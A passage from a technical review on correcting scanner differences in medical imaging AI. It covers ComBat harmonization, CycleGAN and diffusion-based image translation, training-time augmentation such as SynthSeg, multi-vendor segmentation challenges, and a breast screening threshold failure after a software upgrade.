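ComBat reduced the differences in the mammogram measurements to nearly zero. With so many images, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so a significant result did not mean that ComBat had failed. A small study, by contrast, can miss differences that are large enough to matter. Horng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the remaining differences as well as their statistical significance.

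Even if ComBat removes the site differences, a model may not predict disease any better. The scanner effect may have been too small to matter, or ComBat may have removed some of the disease signal along with it. For example, when Kushol and colleagues applied ComBat to every voxel of brain scans, disease classifiers usually became less accurate.

The best evidence that ComBat helps at other hospitals comes from Da-ano's study of cervical cancer patients. The team trained models on patients from Brest to predict whether the tumour would return, then tested them on patients from Nantes and Montreal. Standard ComBat raised balanced accuracy in all three types of model, from 60% to 68%, 79% to 84% and 75% to 79%. The models were not trained on these test patients, but ComBat used their measurements to estimate the correction. The gains are also imprecise because the test set included only 27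 recurrences.

The team's throat cancer results deserve less weight. The test set contained only six non-responders, and some of the published figures contradict one another. For one model, the team reports a balanced accuracy of 82% and a correlation of −0.15 between its predictions and the real outcomes, which is impossible because any balanced accuracy above 50% implies a positive correlation.

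*ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* (2026) extends ComBat to sites that were not part of the original fit. In a test on the Alzheimer's study ADNI, the researchers left out one site at a time and fitted a model on the other 63. Correcting the left-out site's data usually brought them closer to the model's predictions. However, the model predicted cortical thickness from age, sex and diagnosis, whereas diagnostic software has to predict the diagnosis from such measurements. Removing a site's offset would probably bring its measurements closer to the predicted values whether or not it made patients easier to diagnose.

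### A new hospital and its first patient

ComBat can't correct the first patient from a new hospital, because one measurement isn't enough to estimate the site's offset or scale. If a patient's cortex measures 2.68 mm and the expected value is 2.50 mm, the extra 0.18 mm could come from the scanner, the patient or both. If ComBat estimated the offset from that patient alone, it would attribute the whole difference to the scanner and correct the measurement to 2.50 mm, erasing any sign of disease.

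The estimate improves with more people, because their individual deviations partly cancel out. If δ is 1, the typical error in the offset, before ComBat borrows information from other features, is one standard deviation with one person, 0.25 with 16 and 0.18 with 30. The 2025 version of *ComBat-Predict* reports that fewer than five people can be enough to nearly match the results of standard ComBat. But matching standard ComBat doesn't guarantee the right correction. With so few people, the estimate depends heavily on the borrowed information, and it will be wrong for any feature that the new scanner affects in an unusual way.

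Once a hospital has collected enough local scans, it can save its estimated offset and scale and apply them to each new patient. Da-ano, Lucia and colleagues (2021), in *A transfer learning approach to facilitate ComBat-based harmonization of multicentre radiomic features*, tested this on new cervical cancer patients from hospitals whose data had already been used to fit ComBat. With saved estimates and standard ComBat, one type of model had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 when the team refitted ComBat on all patients and 0.84 without harmonization. They note that the saved estimates could not be applied directly to a patient from a hospital outside the fit.

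A hospital could also estimate its correction by scanning the same people, known as travelling subjects, on its own machine and a reference machine. Different disease rates at the two sites then would not affect the correction. Nieto and colleagues note that the equipment can change afterwards.

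## Translating images from one scanner's style to another's

Image translation uses a neural network to change a scan's pixels so that the scan looks as if it came from another machine. Any program can then analyse the result, including a neural network that works directly on the image. ComBat can't help such a network because it corrects measurements after software has made them. The main danger of image translation is that it may also change the anatomy shown in the scan.

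### Training on paired scans

The simplest method needs pairs of images that show the same body in both styles. A network f receives an image a and learns to reproduce its partner b, often by minimizing the average absolute difference between their pixels:

loss = E |f(a) − b|

E is the average over the training pairs. If the network erases a tumour, the loss rises because the partner image still shows it.

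Paired images are easy to obtain for CT kernels, since a scanner can compute both from one raw scan. Tanabe, Kaji and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Conversion for Robust Quantitative Measurements of Archived Chest Computed Tomography*, used 11,052 pairs of slices from 30 patients to convert sharp images to soft ones. Many hospitals keep only the sharp images to save storage space, and the team wanted reliable emphysema scores from them. Their first network was accurate in the lungs but less so in muscle, fat and blood vessels, so they trained a second one on a narrower range of values and blended the two outputs.

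In 30 other smokers, the sharp kernel raised the emphysema score by an average of 11.68 percentage points, and conversion reduced this error to 0.54. The remaining differences in Hounsfield units were about as large as those between repeat scans of a phantom. However, all the images came from one scanner and one pair of kernels.

In MRI, researchers usually have to scan people again on the other machine. Yang and colleagues describe an early example, DeepHarmony, which was trained on scans of 12 people taken on two scanners.

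### CycleGAN and unpaired scans

Most hospitals have no pairs of images showing the same person in both styles. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a collection of images in each style. The two collections can show different people.

It trains four networks together. Generator G converts images x from scanner X to the style of scanner Y, and generator F converts images y in the other direction. Discriminator D(Y) tries to tell real Y images from G's imitations, and D(X) does the same for X. The adversarial loss for G and D(Y) is

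L(adv) = E[log D(Y)(y)] + E[log(1 − D(Y)(G(x)))]

where D(Y)(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image y is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this loss and the generator to lower it, until G's images as a group look like real ones from Y.

Nothing in this loss ties an output to its own input. G could turn patient 1 into a convincing image of patient 2, and patient 2 into patient 1, with no penalty. The cycle loss therefore requires every image to survive a round trip:

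L(cycle) = E|F(G(x)) − x| + E|G(F(y)) − y|

The full loss is the sum of the adversarial losses for both directions plus λ × L(cycle). Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10.

### How CycleGAN can add or erase a tumour

The cycle loss compares only the start and end of the round trip, but a hospital would use the translated image in the middle. G can erase a tumour without penalty if F puts it back. F can do so if G leaves a faint pattern in the image that encodes where the tumour was.

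The adversarial loss can even reward the erasure. Suppose 50% of the images from scanner X show a tumour, but only 10% of those from scanner Y do. For 100 translated images to match Y, only about 10 can show a tumour, so G has to erase at least 40 of the original 50. If instead 90% of the Y images show a tumour, G has to add at least 40. Like ComBat, the method corrects for population shift as if it were acquisition shift.

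In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks on simulated brain scans to convert FLAIR images, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid, to T1-weighted images. For CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR training images showed a tumour, while the share among the T1-weighted training images ranged from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new images and used a separate classifier to look for tumours. The classifier found more tumours in CycleGAN's output when more of the T1-weighted training images contained them. At the extremes, CycleGAN removed tumours from patients' images and added them to images of healthy brains.

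The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the altered tumours are also visible in the published examples. The network trained on image pairs with the simple pixel loss was the most reliable, although it failed to translate tumours if its training data contained none. Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated images for diagnosis, but they don't object to using them as extra training data for other models.

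### Converting CT kernels across manufacturers

An ordinary CycleGAN handles one pair of styles, so converting between any two of seven kernels would take 21 models. The multipath CycleGAN that Krishnan and colleagues published in 2025 gives each kernel its own encoder, which turns an image into an internal code, and its own decoder, which turns the code back into an image. All the kernels share the same kind of code, so any encoder can work with any decoder. The team trained it on 100 lung screening scans per kernel and tested it on another 240.

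For pairs of kernels from the same raw scan, the typical error in the emphysema score was 9.9 to 19.2 percentage points before conversion. It fell to between 0.8 and 2.5 points with the multipath model and between 0.6 and 1.3 points with ordinary CycleGANs.

Scans from different manufacturers were of different people, so the team could only compare groups. The table shows the difference in emphysema score between each group and the Siemens B30f group, in percentage points, adjusted for age, sex and smoking. The "switchable" model is a CycleGAN with a single generator.

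| Original kernel | Before conversion | Ordinary CycleGAN | Switchable CycleGAN | Multipath CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE BONE | +4.1 | −1.0 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| GE LUNG | +12.8 | −4.4 | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| GE STANDARD | −5.1 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Philips C | −4.0 | +1.6 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| Philips D | +11.1 | +0.2 | −4.5 | +2.9 |

All three models brought every group's scores closer to the Siemens group's, but this doesn't prove that the individual scores were right. The team chose which version of each model to keep partly by how well the groups' emphysema scores matched in a separate set of scans. This assumes the groups had similar amounts of emphysema, so if the people scanned on GE machines had less, perfectly matched scores would be wrong.

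Krishnan and colleagues outlined muscle and the fat under the skin before and after conversion to check whether the anatomy had changed. The ordinary CycleGAN often did best on emphysema but altered these tissues the most. The multipath model preserved them better, but it sometimes turned muscle or fat into lung on GE scans, so the team did not use it to measure body composition. They recommend that future studies store the sharp images, because softening a sharp image is safer than trying to restore detail that a soft one lacks.

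### Separate codes for anatomy and contrast

A third family of methods describes each scan with two codes, one for the anatomy and one for the contrast. To translate a scan, a decoder combines that scan's anatomy code with the contrast code of a scan from the target machine.

The network has to learn which differences belong in which code. HACA3, a method for brain MRI, learns this from scans of people who had several types of MRI in one session, since a T1-weighted and a T2-weighted image show the same brain with different contrast. It doesn't need travelling subjects. A third code records image quality, so the decoder can leave out noise and other faults.

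Hays and colleagues trained an improved version, HACA3+, on scans of 996 people from 64 sites and 132 scanners, compared with 21 sites for the original. HACA3+ is also better at handling scans that cut off part of the head. It fills in the missing part from the person's other images but leaves the area blank if none of them shows it.

HACA3+ and HACA3 did not differ significantly in image similarity for 14 travelling subjects with complete scans. HACA3+ was clearly better on artificially cropped scans, and it also scored higher on ON-Harmony, which was not used to train either version. Hays and colleagues credit the larger training set for most of the ON-Harmony gain.

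They also measured brain volumes on scans of the Frequently Traveling Human Phantom from 116 scanners. The table shows the standard deviation between scanners as a percentage of the average volume.

| Region | Original scans | HACA3 | HACA3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral white matter | 6.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Cerebral grey matter | 5.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Thalamus | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Ventricles | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
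| Brainstem | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Both versions made the volumes much more consistent, and the differences between the versions were not significant. For eight of the nine regions tested, the outlines also matched those from the man's first scan significantly better. But that first scan was also the style target, so if the contrast code carried some anatomy, the results would look better than they would in a hospital, where the target scan shows someone else.

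Hays and colleagues cite two independent comparisons that favour HACA3 over ComBat. Lu and colleagues (2025) found HACA3 more consistent than ComBat and DeepHarmony, but results varied substantially between scanners and types of MRI. Ho and colleagues (2026) also found that HACA3 outperformed ComBat. Yang and colleagues cite the Ho study as an example of applying ComBat to the images themselves, which they consider a poor use of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether HACA3 would beat ComBat on measurements such as regional volumes.

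### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image through many small steps. To translate a scan, it needs information about the patient's anatomy and the target style to guide those steps. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unpaired Volumetric Harmonization of Brain MRI with Conditional Latent Diffusion*, compress the whole brain scan into a set of feature maps. They treat each map's mean and standard deviation as style and move them towards the target scan's values before the diffusion steps. A large lesion could also shift these statistics, so the method might treat part of the disease as style.

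In *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025), Scholz, Erdur and colleagues gave a diffusion model separate codes for anatomy and contrast. They made copies of each training image with randomly altered contrast, then trained the anatomy codes to be similar for copies of the same brain and the contrast codes to be similar for different brains with the same alteration. The method needs only one type of MRI and no paired scans.

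The team tested the new method by converting scans of ten ON-Harmony volunteers to the style of a GE scanner. The converted scans matched the real GE scans better than HACA3's did. HACA3 preserved the anatomy but got the contrast wrong, probably because it had not been trained on scans from those scanners. A standard diffusion model without separate codes matched the brightness but changed the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and the shape of the folds in the cortex. Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles and shrinks the cortex, so such changes could mimic or hide the disease. The team tested the new method on only one slice from the middle of each brain.

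### Why similarity scores can miss a lost lesion

Most of these studies compare the translated image with a real scan from the target machine, using two scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness in small areas and averages the results. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between pixels, or MSE. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

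PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Suppose a brain slice has 40,000 pixels, each 1 mm wide, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A translation erases a lesion about 7 mm across, which covers 40 pixels and is 0.3 brighter than the tissue around it. If the rest of the image is perfect, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.001 × 0.3² = 0.00009 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 40.5 dB. A second translation keeps the lesion but makes the whole image 0.03 too bright. Its MSE is 0.0009 and its PSNR is 30.5 dB, which is 10 dB worse than the translation that erased the lesion.

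A conversion method that fools a scanner classifier can still make another model's predictions much worse. When Scholz and colleagues used CycleGAN to convert scans to the style of Guy's Hospital in London, a classifier attributed all of them to Guy's. But applying the same conversion to scans from a third site reduced an age-prediction model's R² from 0.58 to −6.53, far worse than guessing the average age. CycleGAN had not been trained on scans from that site, which may explain much of the failure. HACA3 left R² almost unchanged at 0.57, and the new diffusion method raised it to 0.69.

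A more relevant test is whether software can still find disease after translation. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, used scans of 60 patients with white matter lesions from three centres. They converted the scans to another centre's style, used a network trained at that centre to outline the lesions, and compared its outlines with reference outlines. In several of the six combinations of centres, converting the scans with HACA3 made the outlines substantially less accurate than leaving the scans unconverted. The team's own method, which learns from DICOM headers as well as images, generally maintained or improved accuracy. The team acknowledges that it only partly separates disease from scanner style.

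Such a test should also include healthy people, because lesions that appear only in their translated images were added by the translation. Developers could also repeat Cohen's experiment by training on sites with deliberately different disease rates. Yang and colleagues recommend shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the analysis. If the translated images still seem to predict the shuffled diagnoses, the method may have introduced false signals. The most direct test would be to scan patients on both machines and count how many clinical decisions change after translation.

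### Translation, retraining or a new threshold

None of these studies compared translation with retraining the diagnostic model or changing its threshold. If a new scanner shifts the model's scores but keeps their order, changing the threshold is the better first choice, because it takes little work and can't alter the anatomy in the images. If the order is lost, retraining on local images avoids creating artificial ones, but the hospital needs labelled scans and access to the model, which vendors of commercial products rarely give.

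Translation makes more sense when the software can't be retrained or when several programs need the same corrected image. Emphysema scoring, for example, uses a simple formula that can't be retrained. If a hospital has kept only the sharp-kernel images, Tanabe's results suggest that conversion is much better than a fixed correction. Subtracting the average error of 11.68 points from every score would still leave errors of up to about 10.5 points in either direction for 95% of patients. After conversion, the corresponding range was about 1.6 points either side of the average error.

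## Training for unseen scanners: augmentation and multi-vendor challenges

Augmentation alters the training images, so developers can apply it before they know which hospitals will use the model. In pathology, for example, developers use it to vary stain colours. Image translation instead alters a hospital's scans to suit the model, and it usually needs example images from the new scanner.

### When a random change helps

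In ordinary training, a network f receives an image x, and the training program adjusts f to bring its output closer to the correct answer y. With augmentation, f receives an altered copy t(x), and training minimizes the average loss over both the images and the possible alterations:

average loss = E(x, y) E(t) [loss(f(t(x)), y)]

The answer y stays the same, except that in outlining tasks the outline is rotated or stretched along with the image. This protects the network if the alterations cover the new scanner's effect on the image and the answer is still correct after them.

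The second condition is easy to break. If a developer trains a network to detect emphysema and randomly shifts the brightness of the CT scans, a shift of −100 HU moves healthy lung from −870 to −970 HU. That is below the usual emphysema cutoff of −950, but the label is still "healthy", so the network learns to ignore the density that defines the disease. The same shift does no harm on MRI, where absolute brightness has no fixed meaning. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives another example. Randomly bending a brain scan is fine for a network that outlines structures, but it may change the correct answer for a network that predicts age, because brain shape changes with age.

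For the first condition, Hoffmann recommends random ranges that cover the real effects and go beyond them. For example, MRI coils typically make brightness vary by 10–20% across an image, and the suggested training range goes up to 50%. Much wider ranges can make the task too hard or use up the network's capacity on differences that never occur. Accuracy usually declines gradually as a range moves away from its best setting, so developers don't have to find that setting exactly. They gain nothing by randomizing differences that preprocessing can easily remove, such as head orientation.

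### Stacking simple changes

In *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined nine simple image alterations in a method later known as BigAug. Three change image quality (sharpening, blurring and noise), three change brightness or contrast, and three change shape (rotation, scaling and bending). The method applies each alteration with a 50% chance and at a random strength, so an image receives 4.5 alterations on average.

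The team trained networks on small datasets (26 prostate MRI scans, 16 heart MRI scans and 8 heart ultrasound scans) and tested them on seven other datasets. With random cropping as the only augmentation, the average Dice score was 89 out of 100 on held-out scans from the training datasets and 50 on the other seven. With all nine alterations, the scores rose to 92 and 80. CycleGAN translation reached 64 on the other datasets, even though it had used images from them.

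No single alteration did nearly as well as all nine together. Brightness and contrast, the best single alterations, each raised the average to 64. On one heart MRI dataset, the score was 4 without augmentation, at most 13 with any one alteration and 66 with all nine. That dataset probably differed from the training scans in several ways at once. The most useful alteration was sharpening for prostate MRI and scaling for ultrasound.

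These settings don't suit every task. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (a 2020 paper) applied BigAug to MRI of the spinal cord, and the default settings made the outlines worse. Tuning the settings for the best test result gave some improvement over plain training, but developers can't do that for a hospital whose scans they haven't seen.

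The evidence on noise also conflicts. Adding noise alone raised Zhang's average from 50 to 59, but Guo and colleagues found that it never helped. One possible reason is that Guo's team added noise of a fixed strength to every training image, so the network never saw a clean one. Zhang's BigAug adds noise to only about half the images and varies its strength.

### Simulating the physics

Some scanner effects are too complicated to imitate with simple blurring or contrast changes. For MRI, a developer who has maps of T1, T2 and proton density can put random values of TR and TE into the signal equation and compute the images that other protocols would produce. Unlike a random contrast change, this produces only physically possible combinations of tissue brightness.

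Patient movement is easier to simulate in the raw data than in the finished image. An MRI scanner records the image's spatial frequencies line by line. If the patient's head moves halfway through, the early and late lines describe it in different positions. A simulation can compute the raw data for both positions, combine some lines from each and reconstruct an image with the ghost-like copies seen in real scans, which blurring the finished image doesn't produce.

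Adding an independent random number to each voxel gives simulated CT noise the wrong texture, because the reconstruction kernel filters noise along with the anatomy and so correlates it between neighbouring voxels. Even a physics-based simulation can be inaccurate. Soliman's simulated kernels, for example, altered fine texture much less than real kernels do, so augmentation with them would expose a network to too little of the real change. Developers can check for this by comparing simulated images with real pairs reconstructed from the same raw scan.

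### SynthSeg, from label map to trained network

Domain randomization gives up on realism and varies the images far beyond anything a scanner would produce. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, used it to train a network that outlines brain structures without ever training on a real scan. The starting point is a label map, a three-dimensional image in which each voxel holds the name of a structure instead of a brightness. The team had 1,020 of them, 20 drawn by hand and 1,000 made by software. Each training step works as follows:

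1. Choose a label map at random, then rotate, stretch and bend it.
2. Give each structure a random average brightness between 0 and 255 and a random spread between 0 and 35. Draw the value of each voxel from a normal distribution with that average and spread.
3. Multiply the image by a smooth random pattern, which imitates uneven coil sensitivity, and randomly change the contrast.
4. Blur and resample the image to imitate thick slices, then return it to 1 mm voxels.
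5. Give the image to the network, compare its outlines with the altered label map, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

White matter might have an average brightness of 40 and grey matter 200 in one image, and the order might be reversed in the next. The network can't learn that white matter is bright, so it has to rely on the shapes, positions and borders of structures. Training ran for 300,000 steps, each with a new image, and took about a week on one graphics processor.

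The table compares SynthSeg's Dice scores with those of the same type of network trained on real T1-weighted scans. It also gives the higher of the scores from two adaptation methods, which need retraining or adjustment for each new kind of image.

| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | Better adaptation method | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, main training dataset | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
| T1, Alzheimer's study ADNI | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
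| T1, mix of seven datasets | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| T2 | – | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | – | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | – | 0.62 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored three points lower than the ordinary network on the dataset where ordinary training worked best, but it could handle types of image that the ordinary network could not process at all. Its lead on the T1 datasets in the table is too small to mean much. Most of the reference outlines came from FreeSurfer, which is itself imperfect, so Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good. The CT result comes from only six people.

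SynthSeg's measurements also remained useful for detecting disease. In 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without it, average hippocampal volume differed between the groups by 1.40 standard deviations on T1 scans and 1.24 on thick-slice FLAIR scans of the same people. With SAMSEG, an older program that also adapts to different contrasts, the difference fell from 1.46 to 0.53.

Making SynthSeg's training images more realistic reduced its accuracy. Versions retrained on images that imitated the contrast and resolution of each test dataset scored 2.6 points lower on average than the version trained with fully random settings. Billot and colleagues suggest that the random settings partly make up for errors in the simulation, such as the assumption that brightness within a structure follows a normal distribution.

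Synthetic training also tolerates some mistakes in the label maps. If a map misplaces a boundary, the synthetic image misplaces it in the same way, so the two still match. But *SIAM* (2026), which presents a newer network trained this way, warns that this protects against random errors, not systematic ones. If every map shows the cortex too thick, for example, the network may never see one of normal thickness.

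### Disease that the label maps omit

Label maps without tumours produce images without tumours, so a network trained on those images has to assign the voxels of a real tumour to one of the structures it knows. Billot's team pasted white matter lesions, a common abnormality, into half of the label maps. Leaving out the lesions mainly reduced accuracy on the two ADNI datasets, whose older participants often have them, by an average of 3.9 Dice points. The experiment tested how well the network outlined normal anatomy when lesions were present. The team left tumours and other diseases to future work.

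Developers can add artificial disease to training scans. *VoxelPrompt* (2024), a system for analysing medical scans, combines several randomly placed ellipsoids into one irregular lesion and paints it into a healthy person's scan. The lesion may be brighter than, darker than or about as bright as the surrounding tissue, and a second shape inside it makes its brightness uneven.

Randomizing brightness may work less well for lesions than for anatomy. *Domain-Agnostic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Using Physics-Constrained Synthetic Data* (2024) argues that SynthSeg's approach can give stroke lesions unrealistic contrast. Its alternative, qSynth, draws tissue properties from ranges measured in real data and uses the physics of MRI to compute the image. The difference between the two tasks may explain why Billot found that realism reduced accuracy. The thalamus has much the same shape and position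 in everyone, so a network can find it whatever its brightness. A stroke can have almost any shape and occur almost anywhere, so brightness is one of the main clues to its location, and full randomization removes it.

### Heart MRI from four manufacturers

Public challenges test these methods on scans that the developers have not seen. In the 2020 M&Ms challenge, teams built models to outline three parts of the heart on MRI. *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which came from 375 people at six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada. Teams received 75 labelled cases each from Siemens and Philips scanners, 25 unlabelled cases from GE and none from Canon. The organisers tested the 14 entries on 40 hidden cases from each of the four manufacturers.

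*Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (Full, Isensee and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry, which used nnU-Net, a program that automatically configures a segmentation network, with heavier augmentation than usual. The table gives the average Dice score over the three parts of the heart.

| Method | Siemens | Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
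| Simple network, no augmentation | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.859 |
| nnU-Net, standard augmentation | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Winner | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Best entry designed to remove manufacturer differences | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.856 |

The winner scored about 1.5 points lower on GE and Canon than its average on the two manufacturers it had trained on. The simple network without augmentation had lost about 5 points on GE but only about 1 on Canon, so the winner clearly narrowed the gap on GE, but there was little room for improvement on Canon. The winner also combined ten networks, which probably explains part of its lead on all four manufacturers.

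The results can't fully separate the effects of scanners from those of hospitals. All the Canon cases came from one Barcelona clinic, and the mix of heart diseases differed between sites. Accuracy also differed between two hospitals that both used Siemens scanners. The hospital with lower accuracy had contributed no training cases and used a different scanner model with a stronger magnet.

Three teams used algorithms designed to make scans or features look alike across manufacturers. Two did about as well as the leading augmentation entries, while the third scored lower on GE scans than the simple network. Some other teams trained generative networks to produce extra images in each manufacturer's style, but could not imitate Canon because they had no Canon images to learn from.

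The winning result depended on more than augmentation. Before the final test, Full and colleagues trained networks only on Philips scans and tested them on Siemens scans. They compared instance normalization, which uses each image's own statistics, with batch normalization, which uses statistics from the training images. Both types of layer keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range.

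| Trained on Philips, tested on Siemens | Standard augmentation | Heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalization | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Batch normalization | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Networks trained on Siemens scans scored about 0.88 on the same test. Heavier augmentation nearly closed the gap with batch normalization but slightly widened it with instance normalization, although each score comes from only 15 patients. In the opposite direction, from Siemens to Philips, every version scored at least 0.85, and the team couldn't explain why the two directions differed. Batch normalization isn't always the better choice, since instance normalization improved the Alzheimer's network that Song's team moved from Seoul to ADNI.

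The successor, M&Ms-2, had 360 cases from nine scanners at three Spanish hospitals. *Transforming Heart Chamber Imaging* (2024) explains that the organisers excluded two conditions affecting the right side of the heart from the training set to test whether models could handle unfamiliar disease. nnU-Net again performed best overall.

### Held-out hospitals and scanners in pathology

CAMELYON17, a 2017 challenge on finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, used slides from five Dutch hospitals. All five supplied both training and test slides, so the challenge did not test models on an unseen hospital. The 2021 WILDS benchmark rearranged the data to add that test. Networks trained on slides from three of the hospitals were about 93% accurate on new images from those three but only about 70% on images from a held-out hospital. Domain-generalization algorithms, which are designed to find features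 that work equally well everywhere, did no better than ordinary training.

Later methods have passed 90% on the held-out hospital, some by randomizing the stain colours, so the benchmark's low scores are no longer the best available. This agrees with earlier results from Tellez's team, whose stain augmentation fixed a network that had failed on slides from Utrecht. Stain augmentation starts from a known difference between hospitals, while general algorithms have to learn the differences from a few examples. *AADG* (2022), a study of retinal images, also notes that simple image transformations work very well between medical datasets, in contrast to their results on everyday photographs.

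In the MIDOG challenges, teams build models to find dividing cells in tumours. The 2021 test included scanners absent from the training data, and the best F1 score was about 0.75. That is far above what Aubreville's early networks reached on unfamiliar scanners, but the entrants could train on several scanners, so the improvement can't be credited to better methods alone. The 2022 edition added unfamiliar tumour types, and the best score was about 0.76. The 2025 edition also tested models on randomly chosen and deliberately difficult areas of the slides, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

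### Liver tumours on CT in 2026

*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge to outline liver tumours on CT. The training set had 60 cases from Cairo and 20 from a hospital in Guangzhou. The 70 test cases came from those two hospitals and a second Guangzhou hospital that had supplied no training data. The scanner makers included Siemens, GE, United Imaging and Toshiba.

On venous-phase scans, taken when injected contrast agent has reached the liver's veins, the winner's Dice score was 0.79 in Cairo, 0.72 at the first Guangzhou hospital and 0.75 at the unseen one. The entrants' scores showed no statistically significant differences between centres, which suggests to Elbatel and colleagues that current methods are reasonably robust to scanner differences.

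The test was too weak to show that. It compared only six or seven scores per centre, one for each team, instead of results for individual patients. The teams' scores in Cairo ranged from 0.28 to 0.79, and a difference of several points between hospitals would be hard to detect with that much variation. Elbatel and colleagues say that non-significant comparisons between centres are inconclusive. The unseen hospital's scanners and patients also resembled those in the Chinese training data, and none of the scans used edge-enhancing kernels, the setting that caused some of the worst CT failures.

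The differences were larger on scans without contrast agent. The average score across teams was 0.51 at the unseen hospital, 0.45 at the first Guangzhou hospital and 0.30 in Cairo. Cairo had supplied three quarters of the training cases, so a lack of local examples can't explain its low score. Its non-contrast scans were noisier, but its tumours were also much smaller, with a median volume of 556 mm³ compared with 10,658 mm³ at the first Guangzhou hospital.

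### Large pretrained radiology models

The TriALS winner pretrained its network on 86 public datasets and then adapted it to liver tumours. Elbatel and colleagues found that this kind of pretraining predicted a team's rank better than any other design choice. They also tested two ready-made pretrained models, VoxTell and PASTA.

| Dice score | Cairo, venous phase | Unseen hospital, venous phase | Cairo, no contrast | Unseen hospital, no contrast |
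|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best challenge entry | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| VoxTell | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| PASTA | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

PASTA lost 19 points between Cairo and the unseen hospital on venous-phase scans, so large-scale pretraining did not guarantee stable results. Elbatel and colleagues suspect that PASTA's training data overlapped with the type of scans used in Cairo. VoxTell was steadier, but its training data included the TriALS training cases.

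Pretraining on 86 datasets, instead of the 30 used in the previous year's challenge, raised the winning team's venous-phase score in Cairo from 0.74 to 0.79, but the score stayed at 0.55 for tumours that radiologists could see without contrast agent. Neither result shows whether pretraining narrows the gap between scanners. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same network with and without pretraining and compare how much each version's score drops at a new hospital. Pretraining also doesn't seem to remove the scanner's signature, since the 18 foundation models grouped chest radiographs more by source dataset than by medical finding.

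### Random changes or real scanners

Zhang's prostate experiments allow a rough comparison between augmentation and more varied real data. The team repeated the training with 465 MRI scans from medical centres around the world. The table shows the average Dice score on the same three unseen datasets.

| Training data | Random cropping only | All nine alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 26 scans from one public dataset | 65 | 84 |
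| 465 scans from many centres | 87 | 90 |

Augmenting 26 scans achieved most of the gain that came from collecting 439 more. Augmenting the larger dataset added only two or three points, probably because the real scans already covered much of the same variation. The comparison can't separate the effect of scanner variety from that of the number of patients.

Full's team found that a network trained on 25 Siemens and 25 Philips patients did almost as well on each manufacturer's scans as one trained on 50 patients from that manufacturer alone. With brain scans, however, Kushol's team found that mixing manufacturers without enlarging the training set lowered accuracy. In another experiment, Full's team started with 50 Philips patients and gradually added Siemens ones. About 15 Siemens patients were enough to close the gap that remained after augmentation, and adding more did not reduce accuracy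 on Philips scans.

If a developer knows which scanner a hospital uses, a small labelled set from that scanner will probably help more than further tuning the random changes used in augmentation. An expert can outline the heart in scans from 15 patients in a few days. But in a screening program for a rare cancer, 15 ordinary patients would probably include no cancers, and collecting enough cases could take years.

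*Deep Learning for Cardiac Image Segmentation*, a review, casts doubt on whether developers can collect and label scans for every possible case. Augmentation needs few resources and, unlike collecting scans, can prepare a model for a scanner that doesn't exist yet. But the developer has to guess how that scanner will affect the image, and only real scans from it can show whether the guess was right.

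## Scanner replacements and software upgrades within one hospital

A model used at only one hospital can still receive images from an unfamiliar scanner or software version, because radiology departments replace old machines and manufacturers update the software on those still in use. The mix of patients usually changes little from month to month, so comparing results before and after an upgrade can show the machine's effect more clearly than comparing hospitals.

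### The Aberdeen upgrade

The clearest example is a 2023 study from the breast screening service in Aberdeen. Researchers ran Mia, the commercial product from the large British and Hungarian study, on 55,916 past screening examinations. All the images came from five Hologic machines of the same model, and the version of Mia did not change.

At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the women well and only the threshold was wrong. Kheiron, Mia's developer, had calibrated it on several types of machine, including an older Hologic model, but not on the machine used here.

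The team then gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations to use in choosing a threshold for Aberdeen. With the new threshold, Mia's recall rate on four of the machines jumped on a particular date and stayed high. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

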